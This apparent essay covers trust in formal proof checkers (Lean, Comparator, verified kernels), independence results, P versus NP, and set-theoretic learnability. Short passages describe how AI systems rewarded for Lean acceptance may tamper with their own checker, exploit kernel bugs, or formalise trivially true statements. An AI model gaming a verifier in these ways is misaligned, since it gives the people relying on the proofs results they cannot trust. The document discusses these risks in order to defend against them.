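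Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, uses Comparator in a benchmark of open mathematical problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the set-up. The AI system works in a container with no network access, and only the text of its Lean proof leaves the container. If the system has tampered with its own copy of Lean, this makes no difference. Comparator compiles the text in a sandbox inside a second container, then accepts the proof only if it meets three conditions:

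1. The theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to Epoch's trusted copy.
2. The proof uses no axioms beyond the standard three.
3. The whole proof passes the kernel again from scratch.

Epoch still has to rely on the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. Comparator can also run several independently written kernels, so a false proof would have to pass all of them. Kumar's demonstration shows that this is possible, but it is much harder than passing one.

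### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

No kernel can check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose an engineer wants a proof that the chlorine level in a water plant never exceeds a limit, with both measured in whole units, and formalises this as "limit − level is at least 0". In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0 and the statement is true however high the level goes. An AI system could prove it in one line, and every kernel would correctly accept the proof.

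Real cases are usually subtler. Paul Erdős's problem 741 asks about the "density" of a set of whole numbers without specifying which of several definitions applies. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open.

A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people can check it more easily, but they still have to check it. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) reports that the files for the ten results OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026 listed the review status as "agent-reviewed".

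### Checkers that come with proofs

A proof that a checker follows the written rules of its logic would eliminate kernel bugs, and Gödel's second theorem does not rule out such a proof. The theorem applies only to the further claim that the rules never produce a contradiction. Projects that verify checkers therefore have to assume something to prove that claim.

In 2006 John Harrison verified a detailed model of the kernel of HOL Light, a proof checker that uses higher-order logic, which is weaker than ZFC. The kernel is only about 400 lines long. Working in HOL Light itself, Harrison proved that the logic without its axiom of infinity is consistent. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom asserting that a much larger infinite collection exists. His model left out the rules for introducing definitions, and he did not verify the actual code.

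Candle, a version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented in 2022, closes the gap between model and code. It is built on CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved to produce machine code that does what the source code specifies. Abrahamsson and colleagues proved that every theorem Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic, meaning true in every suitable universe of sets, and their proof covers the machine code that runs. They worked in HOL4, which uses the same logic as HOL Light and so cannot prove that such a universe exists. ZFC can prove this, so an agent that accepts ZFC faces no independent question about Candle's logic. The agent still has to rely on the hardware and on HOL4, which checked the proof.

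MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a similar project for Rocq, carried out in Rocq. It provides a checker for a large part of Rocq's logic, with a proof that the checker accepts all valid proofs and no invalid ones. The project assumes that simplifying any well-formed expression eventually ends. No fully simplified expression proves "false", so this assumption implies that the logic is consistent. Rocq therefore cannot prove the assumption unless Rocq is inconsistent. In 2024 the project also took for granted Rocq's test for whether recursive definitions are acceptable, a test that Carneiro identifies as a past source of soundness bugs.

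Carneiro's own project, Lean4Lean, is a kernel for Lean written in Lean. He could not assume that simplification always ends, because some Lean expressions are known to simplify forever, so the kernel abandons a check after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions. That limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The check took 59 minutes in his test, compared with 45 for the official kernel.

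By 2024 Carneiro had proved some basic properties of Lean's rules, but others he needed were still conjectures. One was that an expression cannot have two essentially different types. He thought he had proved this in 2019, but the proof relied on the faulty lemma. Lean4Lean follows the official kernel's code closely, so it reproduces most of the bugs and oddities he found there. That makes it less useful as an independent check, but a proof that Lean4Lean is correct would be good evidence about the official kernel too.

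The Lean Language Reference still calls Lean4Lean partially verified. It lists two newer kernels, con-leche and con-ron, as verified, but includes the soundness of Lean's logic among the assumptions that remain after all the recommended checks.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

Sergei Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency after all, if we are more careful about what counts as a proof. PA cannot prove the single statement that no n codes a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov instead treats consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each n, and proves the series with two things:

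- a procedure that takes any n and produces a PA proof of the n-th statement;
- a PA proof that the procedure always works.

Both are finite, and a computer can check them. The proofs that Artemov's procedure produces use more and more of PA's induction axioms as n grows, which is why he calls the whole proof non-compact. If a fixed finite set of axioms were enough for every n, and PA could prove this, then PA could also prove the single statement that PA is consistent, contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

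The standard reply is that Artemov has changed what it means to prove consistency. PA can prove that it proves every statement in the series, but it cannot conclude that they are all true without also proving that its proofs are reliable. Artemov agrees that his method adds no theorems to PA and that PA still cannot prove the single statement that it is consistent.

His standard also seems too easy to meet. Weaver's argument about proofs of 0 = 1 gives a much simpler procedure, which either checks that n doesn't code such a proof or derives the n-th statement from the contradiction. PA can verify that this always works. But PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" can verify the same of a version adapted to its own proofs, and that theory also proves itself inconsistent. So a proof of this kind should not persuade anyone to trust a theory.

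Dan Willard instead weakened the arithmetic. From the 1990s, he built theories whose axioms do not guarantee that every pair of numbers has a product. Such a theory can still describe multiplication as a relation between three numbers, but it cannot prove that repeated squaring always gives a result. Gödel's argument relies on numbers that grow in this way to code statements about proofs. Willard could therefore add an axiom stating the theory's own consistency, for a suitable definition of proof, without causing a contradiction.

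Willard's theories are exceptions to a loose reading of Gödel's theorem, and they can include many of PA's universal theorems. The usual reply is that a theory without ordinary multiplication is too weak for most mathematics. Its consistency proof also gives no new assurance, because its consistency is one of the theory's axioms. The reason to believe that axiom is Willard's own proof, which uses stronger mathematics from outside the theory.

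### How much of the risk comes from independence

If Lean's axioms were inconsistent, somebody could in principle discover it, because a contradiction is a finite proof. Per Martin-Löf's 1971 type theory had a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction from it. Lean's universes avoid that problem, and nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. SRP, the much stronger system behind Friedman's clique statement, also proves that Lean is consistent, and set theorists widely regard SRP as consistent.

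An inconsistency in Lean would matter to a particular decision only if the proof behind that decision depended on it, and most theorems need far weaker axioms than Lean provides. An agent that doubts inaccessible cardinals could look for a proof of the same theorem in ZFC or PA. Bresolin and Mamino suggest translating Lean proofs about whole numbers into a checker based on set theory, though they are unsure whether this would be practical.

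By contrast, people found several ways to make Lean accept false proofs in the summer of 2026 alone, all of which exploited mistakes in software. An AI system that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof has an incentive to find more such mistakes. If it also writes the formal statement, it can do something even easier and choose one that is trivial to prove. Independence therefore seems to account for a very small part of the risk of accepting an AI-written proof. Reading the formal statement and checking the proof with a second kernel would reduce that risk far more than a proof that Lean's axioms are consistent.

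## Whether P versus NP could be independent

Checking a formal proof usually takes far less time than finding one. The P versus NP problem is whether such gaps are unavoidable. Computer scientists have tried to solve it for 55 years, and some have wondered whether the usual axioms are enough to prove either answer.

### Problems whose solutions are easy to check

P consists of the yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most about nᵏ steps for some fixed k, where n is the length of the input. NP consists of the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can be painstaking to solve even though a completed grid takes seconds to check.

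The standard NP problem is SAT, which asks whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes a logical formula true. For example, "(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z)" is true when y and z are both true. Anyone can check one choice quickly, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible choices. Every NP problem translates into SAT in polynomial time, so P = NP if and only if some program solves SAT in polynomial time.

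Many practical tasks are NP problems, whose solutions can be checked quickly. Examples are finding a key that decrypts a message, a route that visits every depot within 1,000 kilometres, and a formal proof of at most n symbols. Aaronson's 2003 survey *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?* quotes a 1956 letter in which Gödel told John von Neumann that a fast enough method for finding such proofs would let machines do all the mental work of mathematicians on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms.

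The problem was still open in early December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP.

### The logical form of the question

P ≠ NP is the claim that for every program and every polynomial time limit, there is a formula that the program fails to answer correctly within the limit. This is not a universal statement, because a counterexample would be a program that succeeds on every formula, and no finite calculation could confirm that. P ≠ NP has the same form as the twin prime conjecture.

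A proof that P versus NP is independent of PA would not settle the question the way a proof of independence would settle Goldbach's conjecture. P might still equal NP because of a program that PA cannot prove correct.

However, some universal statements are close to P ≠ NP. One is that, for every n above some given limit, no circuit with at most n^(log n) gates solves SAT for formulas of length n. A circuit is a fixed network of "and", "or" and "not" gates that handles inputs of a single length. A computer can check the statement for any particular n by trying all the circuits. The statement implies P ≠ NP, because a polynomial-time program can be turned into circuits of polynomial size. A proof that this stronger statement is independent of PA would show that it is true, and would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

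### Why some people suspected independence

Aaronson's survey describes P ≠ NP as close to a claim that its own proof is hard to find. Two known barriers to proving the conjecture give this description some support.

The first barrier involves oracles, which are imaginary devices that tell a program in one step whether an input belongs to some fixed set. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. An argument that remains valid whatever oracle the programs can use therefore cannot settle whether P equals NP.

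Juris Hartmanis and John Hopcroft proved an independence result using a program that defines an oracle and searches for ZF proofs about P and NP relative to that oracle. If the program found a proof of either answer, it would switch to an oracle that makes that answer wrong. If ZF is consistent, no such proof exists, so the program never switches and its oracle is the empty set. An empty oracle adds no computational power, so P versus NP relative to it is the ordinary P versus NP problem. As Aaronson explains, the independence comes from the roundabout way the program describes the empty set.

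Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found the other barrier, known as natural proofs, in 1993. Researchers had often shown that a function needs large circuits in three steps:

1. Define a measure of complexity.
2. Show that every function with small circuits has a low score.
3. Show that the function in question has a high score.

Under any reasonable measure, random functions also score high. However, cryptographers think they can build pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits but can't be distinguished from random functions by any efficient test. A measure that is easy enough to calculate would distinguish them, because pseudorandom functions score low and random ones score high. A proof of this type that SAT needs large circuits would therefore break ciphers that most experts expect to be secure.

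Both barriers exclude methods of proof, but neither shows that no proof exists from a given set of axioms. Aaronson concluded in 2003 that P ≠ NP is definitely either true or false, but that people may be unable to prove which. He has since become more sceptical about independence. In *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?*, he calls independence from systems like ZF possible but "rather unlikely". In *Aaronson's Summary of Incompleteness* (2017), Friedman reports that Aaronson considers it "far fetched".

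### What an independence proof would reveal

In 1991 Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi showed that a strong form of independence would have surprising consequences for algorithms. Let PA⁺ be PA with every true universal statement added as an axiom. No algorithm can recognise these axioms, so nobody could use PA⁺ in practice. PA⁺ proves that PA is consistent, and it proves Goldbach's conjecture if the conjecture is true, but it cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which is not a universal statement.

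To state their result, we can use the Ackermann function A and let α(n) be the largest i for which A(i, i) is at most n. This function grows without limit, but extremely slowly. It equals 3 for every n from 61 until n reaches A(4, 4), which is about a tower of seven twos. One form of the theorem is:

If PA⁺ does not prove P ≠ NP, some program for SAT takes about n^(α(n) + 2) steps and, for infinitely many N, is correct for all formulas with lengths from N to A(N, N).

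The proof uses a list of all programs in which each program appears infinitely often. The i-th entry, Mᵢ, must stop within nⁱ steps on inputs of length n, so every polynomial-time program appears somewhere with enough time to finish. Let R(i) be the smallest input length by which each of the first i entries has made a mistake on SAT. If P ≠ NP, every entry eventually makes a mistake, so R(i) exists for every i.

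Suppose that R(i) never exceeds g(i), for some function g that PA proves total. Then for every i, each of the first i entries makes a mistake on some formula of length at most g(i). This is a true universal statement, and a computer can check it for any given i by running the entries on all formulas up to that length. PA⁺ has the statement as an axiom, and P ≠ NP follows from it.

So if P ≠ NP but PA⁺ cannot prove it, R must exceed every such g infinitely often. For infinitely many i, one of the first i entries makes no mistakes on formulas of length up to g(i), where g can grow much faster than the Ackermann function. We don't know which entry, but we can write a program that tries the first α(n) entries on any formula of length n. It uses each entry to look for a solution, fixing one variable at a time, and answers "yes" only after checking that a solution is correct. This program answers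 correctly on the long stretches of formula lengths that the theorem describes.

If P = NP, the same program works for all sufficiently long formulas. PA⁺ also proves P = NP in that case, because "this program, with this time limit, is right about every formula" is a true universal statement. So if PA⁺ could neither prove nor disprove P = NP, then P ≠ NP would be true, but only barely.

People sometimes quote the theorem without limiting it to the stretches. Istrate's *P vs NP and Peano Arithmetic* attributes to Ben-David and Halevi a version in which SAT has an algorithm that takes n^f(n) steps, for an extremely slow-growing f. The proof gives that speed only on the stretches.

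The theorem doesn't rule out independence from PA itself. P ≠ NP might follow from a true universal statement that PA cannot prove, and SAT could then be as hard as most people expect. But Aaronson notes that every known technique for proving a statement independent of PA, except Gödel's, also proves it independent of PA⁺. Urquhart (2008), in *If "NP is not in P/poly" is barely true*, likewise knows of no other exception. So with present methods, an independence proof would have to show that SAT is almost easy on these stretches. The same argument works for ZFC, with functions that ZFC proves total.

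This would be important for cryptographic theory, which defines security by what happens as keys grow without limit, but much less useful for decrypting an actual message. For any formula of at least 61 symbols that is short enough to write down, the program in the proof tries only three entries from its list, and there is no reason to expect any of them to solve SAT. The first good stretch of formula lengths could begin far beyond any practical length.

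### Unprovability in weak arithmetic

Logicians have proved some unconditional results about theories much weaker than PA. In 1979 Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton showed that one such theory cannot prove P ≠ NP. Vladimir Sazonov then studied a theory, T, that formalizes reasoning about polynomial-time calculations on strings but cannot prove that exponentially long strings exist.

T cannot prove that SAT takes exponential time. If it could, then T plus the assumption that some program solves SAT would prove that exponentially long strings exist, because the record of the program's run on a hard enough formula would be such a string. Sazonov showed that T cannot prove this even with that assumption, using the fact that these strings would allow T to prove its own consistency. His result doesn't apply to weaker lower bounds. No one knows whether T can prove that SAT takes at least n^(log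 n) steps, which would be enough to show that P ≠ NP.

In the 1990s, Razborov used the idea behind natural proofs to rule out proofs of even the modest bounds in still weaker theories. He showed that if sufficiently secure pseudorandom generators exist, a theory called S²₂ cannot prove that any NP problem needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

These theories also fail to prove much easier theorems. Claude Shannon showed by counting that most yes-or-no functions of n bits need enormous circuits, because there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions and far fewer small circuits. Aaronson calls this argument almost the epitome of triviality, but S¹₂, a relative of Razborov's theory that can formalise many known lower bounds, cannot formalise it.

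More recent work concerns APC₁, a somewhat stronger theory that supports reasoning about probabilities. *Unprovability of Strong Complexity Lower Bounds in Bounded Arithmetic* (2023) describes it as suitable for formalising several existing circuit lower bounds, and shows that APC₁ cannot prove certain separations much stronger than P ≠ NP. In 2024 Lijie Chen, Jiatu Li and Igor Oliveira applied reverse mathematics to complexity theory and found that several lower bounds are equivalent, over a weak base theory, to versions of the pigeonhole principle. It follows that, under a plausible cryptographic assumption, APC₁ cannot prove a textbook theorem, easily provable in PA, about how long a one-tape Turing machine takes to recognise palindromes.

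A failure in one of these theories is therefore little reason to expect a failure in PA, let alone ZFC. Elementary function arithmetic (EFA), the system in Friedman's conjecture, is stronger than these theories but weaker than PA. According to a reply in the mailing-list thread *Aaronson's Summary of Incompleteness*, nobody yet knows how to show that P versus NP is independent even of EFA.

### The results of late 2026

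In October 2026, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known strengthening of P ≠ NP that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis states that for some c > 0, every program for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is now the number of variables. 3-SAT is the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions with three variables each.

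OpenAI published an algorithm that beats this bound for every c, with a Lean proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, also with a Lean proof, that an internal Claude model discovered. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed a month later.

Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 to the power of a constant times n·log log n/√(log n). If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the algorithm would take 2^65,536 steps for 65,536 variables, as many as there are assignments to try. It would be faster than trying them all only for formulas with more variables. The algorithm also gives no improvement for some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set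 of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Researchers failed for 27 years to prove the hypothesis because it is false. Anyone who had taken their failure as a sign of independence would have been wrong.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The statement concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table, the permanent is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and column, and the determinant subtracts half of those products instead of adding them. The determinant can be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications. The new proofs confirm Leslie Valiant's conjecture from the late 1970s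 that the permanent cannot.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that both proofs end with diagonalisation, the technique Turing used for the halting problem, which should be how they avoid the natural proofs barrier. Anthropic's paper shows that computing an n × n permanent takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c. This bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but slowly. If c were 1, the bound for a 256 × 256 table would be 65,536 operations, the same as the number of entries in the table. The best known methods take about 2²⁵⁶ operations.

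Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains why P ≠ NP doesn't follow from VP ≠ VNP. Programs can do more with their inputs than add and multiply them, so the permanent might still be easy for an ordinary program. Fortnow thinks that P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson disagrees. According to Basu and Sabin, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. A day earlier, he had raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 per cent after the November proofs. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 per cent after the October refutation.

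The November proofs slightly weaken the case for independence. Many computer scientists had considered VP ≠ VNP well out of reach, but it was proved by combining fairly familiar techniques in a new way. This is only one example, though, and P ≠ NP is probably much harder to prove.

### Choosing a key length

An engineer choosing a key length needs to know how much computation an attack on keys of that length would take. For example, can any circuit with at most 2¹⁰⁰ gates recover a 128-bit key from a few known messages? This question is finite, so it cannot be independent of PA, although the obvious proof would have to check too many circuits to be feasible.

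The answer to P versus NP would not settle whether a cipher is secure in practice. Suppose P = NP, but the fastest attack takes n¹⁶ steps for an n-bit key. Breaking a 256-bit key would then take 2¹²⁸ steps, as many as trying every 128-bit key. Now suppose P ≠ NP and the fastest attack takes 2^(n/100) steps. This is exponential, but a 256-bit key could be broken in about six steps. P ≠ NP also guarantees only that some instances of SAT are hard, whereas a cipher is secure only if almost all of its keys are hard to find. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards institute NIST, told Basu and Sabin that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

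The US government made a decision of this kind on 2 December 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, though officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". One reason for acting anyway, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026), is that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. The NSA needed to judge how soon particular attacks might become practical, which it could do without an answer to P versus NP.

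An attacker doesn't need the answer either. If an AI system found a program that solved large SAT problems quickly, it could use the program without proving that it works on every formula, because it could check each solution. The same is true of a planner looking for a short route. A proof that P = NP would add a guarantee about inputs of every length, which neither the attacker nor the planner would need.

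## A learning problem that depends on the size of the continuum

A question about 128-bit keys is finite, so PA can settle it in principle. But machine learning theorists often allow infinitely many possible inputs, which can make a question independent even of ZFC. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) describes a task for which the existence of a successful learner depends on how many infinite sizes are smaller than that of the continuum, the set of all real numbers. A version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019.

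### Choosing an advertisement

Suppose the owner of a website wants to show the advertisement that appeals to the largest share of its visitors. Each advertisement targets a group, such as sports fans, but the owner doesn't know who will visit and has only a random sample of visitors. In the general problem, which Ben-David and colleagues call EMX (short for "estimating the maximum" in the 2019 version), a learner receives independent draws from an unknown probability distribution. It must choose, from a given family of sets, one whose probability is close to the highest in the family.

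This is easy if the pool of advertisements is small. If there are 1,000 advertisements, the owner can pick the one with the most fans in the sample. By a standard bound on sampling error, a sample of about 8,500 visitors gives at least a 95 per cent chance of choosing an advertisement within 5 percentage points of the best.

The independent case has a far larger pool, in which each visitor is a real number between 0 and 1. The family contains every finite set of these numbers. Only finitely many numbers have any chance of being drawn, but the learner doesn't know which ones or how many. The learner succeeds if some fixed number of draws is enough, whatever the distribution, for it to name a finite set with total probability above 2/3 at least two times in three.

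The learner has to add numbers it hasn't seen, because the sample alone may cover too little of the distribution. If the distribution is spread evenly over a million numbers, the set of 17 draws has a probability of at most 0.000017.

### Compressing a finite set

Ben-David and colleagues show that this is possible exactly when two players can always win a certain game together. Alice receives a finite set and sends Bob at most k of its members. To win, Bob must reply with a finite set that contains everything Alice received. They can agree on a strategy beforehand, but k must be the same for all sets, however large.

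For sets of whole numbers, k = 1 is enough. If Alice receives {3, 8, 20}, she sends 20, and Bob replies with every number from 0 to 20. The same method works for fractions because they fit into a single list, such as 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3 and so on. Alice sends whichever of her fractions comes last in the list.

The real numbers can't all be put in a single list, so Alice has no strategy for compressing every pair to one number. Suppose she had one. Take any infinite list of real numbers. Bob's reply to each number on the list is finite, so all these replies together contain only countably many numbers, and some real number x is in none of them. If Alice receives x and a number y from the list, she can't send y, because Bob's reply would leave out x. She must send x, and Bob's reply must contain y. This holds for every y on the list, so Bob's reply to x would have to contain the whole infinite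 list, which is impossible because his reply is finite.

Alice may need to send only two numbers. Let ℵ₀ be the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ the next infinite size, and so on. If the continuum hypothesis is true, the continuum has size ℵ₁, and the numbers between 0 and 1 can be ordered so that each has only countably many before it. For each number, Alice and Bob agree on a list of those that come before it. Suppose Alice receives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.5 comes last in the ordering. If 0.2 is 7th on the list for 0.5 and 0.9 is 40th, she sends 0.5 and 0.9. Bob replies with 0.5 and the first 40 numbers on its list, which include 0.2. The same strategy works for a set of a million numbers, with Alice still sending only two.

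In general, k numbers are enough if and only if the collection they come from is smaller than ℵₖ.

A winning strategy can be turned into a learner. Suppose k = 2 and the learner has 17 draws. It works out Bob's reply to every pair of them and outputs all the replies together. Given an 18th draw, Alice could compress all 18 to two of them, and the 18th is no more likely than any other to be one of the two. If it isn't one of them, both are in the learner's sample, so the output contains the 18th draw. The learner therefore misses a new draw at most 2/18, or 1/9, of the time. This means its output leaves out a probability of at most 1/9 on average, so it can leave out 1/3 or more at most a third of the time. The same argument works for any k with 9k − 1 draws.

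Conversely, suppose a learner succeeds with d draws. Give Alice slightly more than 3d/2 numbers, and consider the distribution spread evenly over them. If the learner's output included only those of her numbers that it had drawn, it would cover less than two-thirds of them and fail. So for some draws, the output must include one of Alice's numbers that was not drawn. Alice can leave that number out, and Bob can recover it by applying the learner to the numbers she sends. Saving even one number limits how large the collection can be.

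A learner for the finite sets of real numbers therefore exists exactly when there are only finitely many infinite sizes between those of the whole numbers and the continuum. ZFC cannot settle whether this condition holds. In some universes that obey ZFC, the continuum has size ℵ₁ and 17 draws are enough, while in others it is larger than every ℵₖ and no fixed number of draws is enough.

The independent statement is that some function from samples to finite sets succeeds for every distribution. It doesn't concern any particular data set or program. The 2019 version has "undecidable" in its title, but Taylor (2019) prefers "independent" in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*.

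The result also limits the search for a general theory of learning. For ordinary yes-or-no classification, a class of rules is learnable, under mild conditions, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Finitely many points and rules are therefore enough to show that it is at least 5, for example. Ben-David and colleagues prove that no measure with this finite property can identify the learnable cases of EMX. This is because two universes of set theory can contain the same real numbers and finite sets even though only one of them contains a learner.

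### Learners that no computer can run

The axiom of choice guarantees that Alice's ordering exists, but it gives no way to tell which of two numbers comes first. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, asks what happens if the players must use a more orderly strategy.

Suppose small changes in Alice's numbers never cause a jump in what she sends. Hart shows that she must always leave out the number of the same rank, for example the largest of three. If she leaves out the largest, she sends 0.1 and 0.2 whenever she receives 0.1, 0.2 and any larger number t. Bob's finite reply can't contain every possible t, so the strategy fails.

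Hart extends this argument to all Borel measurable functions, which include practically every function people write down in analysis. ZFC proves that no Borel measurable learner exists, whatever the size of the continuum. He suggests changing the title of the 2019 paper to "EMX-learning is impossible". He also calls the choice of real numbers a red herring, since fractions would label the visitors just as well. With fractions, one number is enough for Alice, so eight draws are enough for a learner.

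Ben-David and colleagues had written that their case may not arise in practice. By 2019 they had traced the problem to defining a learner as any function rather than as an algorithm.

### Computable learners

In *On Learnability with Computable Learners* (2020), Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues took up that suggestion and required both the learner and the rules it outputs to be computable. This makes some classes harder to learn. In one of their examples, the i-th rule answers "yes" to 2i, and also to 2i + 1 if program i halts on input i. It answers "no" to everything else. A learner that has seen only that 2i is a "yes" must output the i-th rule, because no other rule in the class fits. Applying that rule to 2i + 1 would then show whether the program halts. So no computable learner can always output a suitable rule from the class, even though the class has a VC dimension of only 1.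 A computable learner can succeed if it may also output rules from outside the class.

For computable learners, a dimension can still identify exactly which classes are learnable when there are finitely many labels. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025) found one in *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*.

Agarwal and colleagues also expected that requiring learners to be computable would rule out independence results like the one for EMX. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) showed that a different kind of independence remains, because no algorithm can decide which classes in certain computable families are learnable. If ZFC is sound for arithmetic, infinitely many of these cases are independent of it, for the same reason that some halting questions are.

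*Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) had already given an explicit example, a class of yes/no rules defined from a list of all pairs of ZFC theorems. A rule in the class may answer "yes" at position n only if the n-th pair consists of a statement and its negation. If ZFC is consistent, there are no such pairs, so the only rule is to answer "no" everywhere, and learning it takes no data. If ZFC is inconsistent, it proves everything, so there are infinitely many positions where either answer is possible, and the class has no learner. Proving that the class is learnable would therefore prove that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot do unless it is inconsistent.

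The independent statements here are about arithmetic, not the continuum. Sterkenburg notes that most experts on the foundations of mathematics think arithmetical statements have definite answers, whereas they disagree about the continuum hypothesis. The example is also harmless in practice, because someone who needs the answer at position n can look up the n-th pair and check whether one theorem is the negation of the other.

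### Tossing a coin

New results involving the continuum continue to appear. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) study learners that see only positive examples. Medical records, for instance, list confirmed cases of a disease but rarely show that someone doesn't have it.

The class of rules uses a very large set A and an infinite list of extra points, called markers. Each rule labels as "yes" either a single point or all of A plus one marker. If a learner has seen several members of A and no marker, it must either output a rule for a single point, which misses most of what it has seen, or guess a marker. If the guess is wrong, that marker could be a very common negative case.

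A learner that tosses coins can choose at random among 1,000 markers, so the chance of including any particular wrong one is at most 1 in 1,000. This approach provably works in ZFC. A deterministic learner's choice can vary only with the sample. If A is no larger than the continuum, the learner can vary its choice enough by assigning a different real number to each member of A. But A has size ℵ_ω, the smallest size above every ℵₖ for finite k, and ZFC doesn't settle whether the continuum is that large. Under the generalised continuum hypothesis, which extends the continuum hypothesis to all infinite sizes, no deterministic learner works. The proof uses an infinite analogue of Ramsey's theorem that GPT-6-Pro suggested.

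ZFC determines which classes are learnable without randomness on every domain smaller than ℵ_ω, including every countable one. An agent that somehow faced the independent case could use a randomized learner.

### The spectral gap of an infinite material

An independence result in physics depends on an infinite limit but not on arbitrary functions. A material's spectral gap is the energy needed to raise it from its lowest energy level to the next, and it affects how the material behaves at low temperatures. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can always tell from the forces between neighbouring particles whether an infinite two-dimensional lattice has a gap. They encoded programs in the forces so that whether the lattice has a gap depends on whether a program halts. For any sound axioms, there is therefore a specific set of forces for which the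 axioms can neither prove nor disprove that the lattice has a gap.

A real sample contains finitely many particles, so in the model its gap is the difference between two eigenvalues of a finite matrix, which a computer can calculate to any accuracy. But the matrix grows exponentially with the number of particles, so physicists often calculate the gap for small lattices and extrapolate. This can fail in Cubitt and his colleagues' construction, where the energy levels can follow one pattern up to a certain lattice size and then change abruptly. No algorithm can predict that size in every case. The particles in the construction need a huge number of internal states, so this mechanism is unlikely to occur in known materials.

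### Determinism and the axioms of set theory

In *Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory*, Clarke-Doane (2025) argues that set theory can affect whether a physical theory is deterministic, meaning that the present allows only one future. He compares two extensions of ZFC. One adds the axiom that every set is constructible. The other adds large cardinal axioms strong enough to make a broad class of definable sets of real numbers measurable, meaning that they have a well-defined length, area or volume. If every set is constructible, some of these sets are not measurable.

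His simplest example is an equation of the kind that describes heat flow, whose coefficient has one value on a set W and another elsewhere. W comes from a definable ordering of the real numbers. If the large cardinals exist, W has a well-defined area and the equation has exactly one solution. If every set is constructible, W may have no well-defined area. An integral in the equation is then undefined, so the equation has no meaning.

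Clarke-Doane offers this only as an illustration and accepts that his more physical examples don't have such coefficients. One of them is reconstructing an image from noisy data. A standard method uses a number λ to balance closeness to the data against smoothness. ZFC proves that each λ gives exactly one image, and it is also enough to handle a common rule for choosing λ. The extra axioms matter only when Clarke-Doane requires the choice of λ to work under every possible infinite schedule for refining the calculation. Without the large cardinal axioms, a claim that the method works "for almost all data" may then have no definite meaning, because the relevant set of data may not be measurable.

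This requirement is much stronger than anything software could need. There are uncountably many infinite schedules, but programs can generate only countably many of them. If the requirement covers only those schedules, the relevant sets are measurable in ZFC. In any case, an engineer would test a few schedules on images with finitely many pixels.

### Replacing the infinite model

This independence disappears in a finite model. Some of the practical difficulty can remain, but for EMX none does. If a website identifies its visitors by 64-bit numbers, the set of all possible visitors is finite, and a learner can output that set without seeing any data. The owner's real problem, choosing from a limited pool of advertisements, does not depend on the continuum.

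The spectral gap is more troublesome because its independence comes from questions about whole numbers. That independence disappears only when the size of the lattice is limited, and even then the calculation may be far too long to carry out. Physicists often use an infinite lattice because it is simpler than a very large finite one. If the infinite question is independent, they lose that shortcut and have to estimate the gap for the size they care about. An agent choosing a material could also make a sample and measure it.

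## What thousands of open problems attempted by AI show about how often independence occurs

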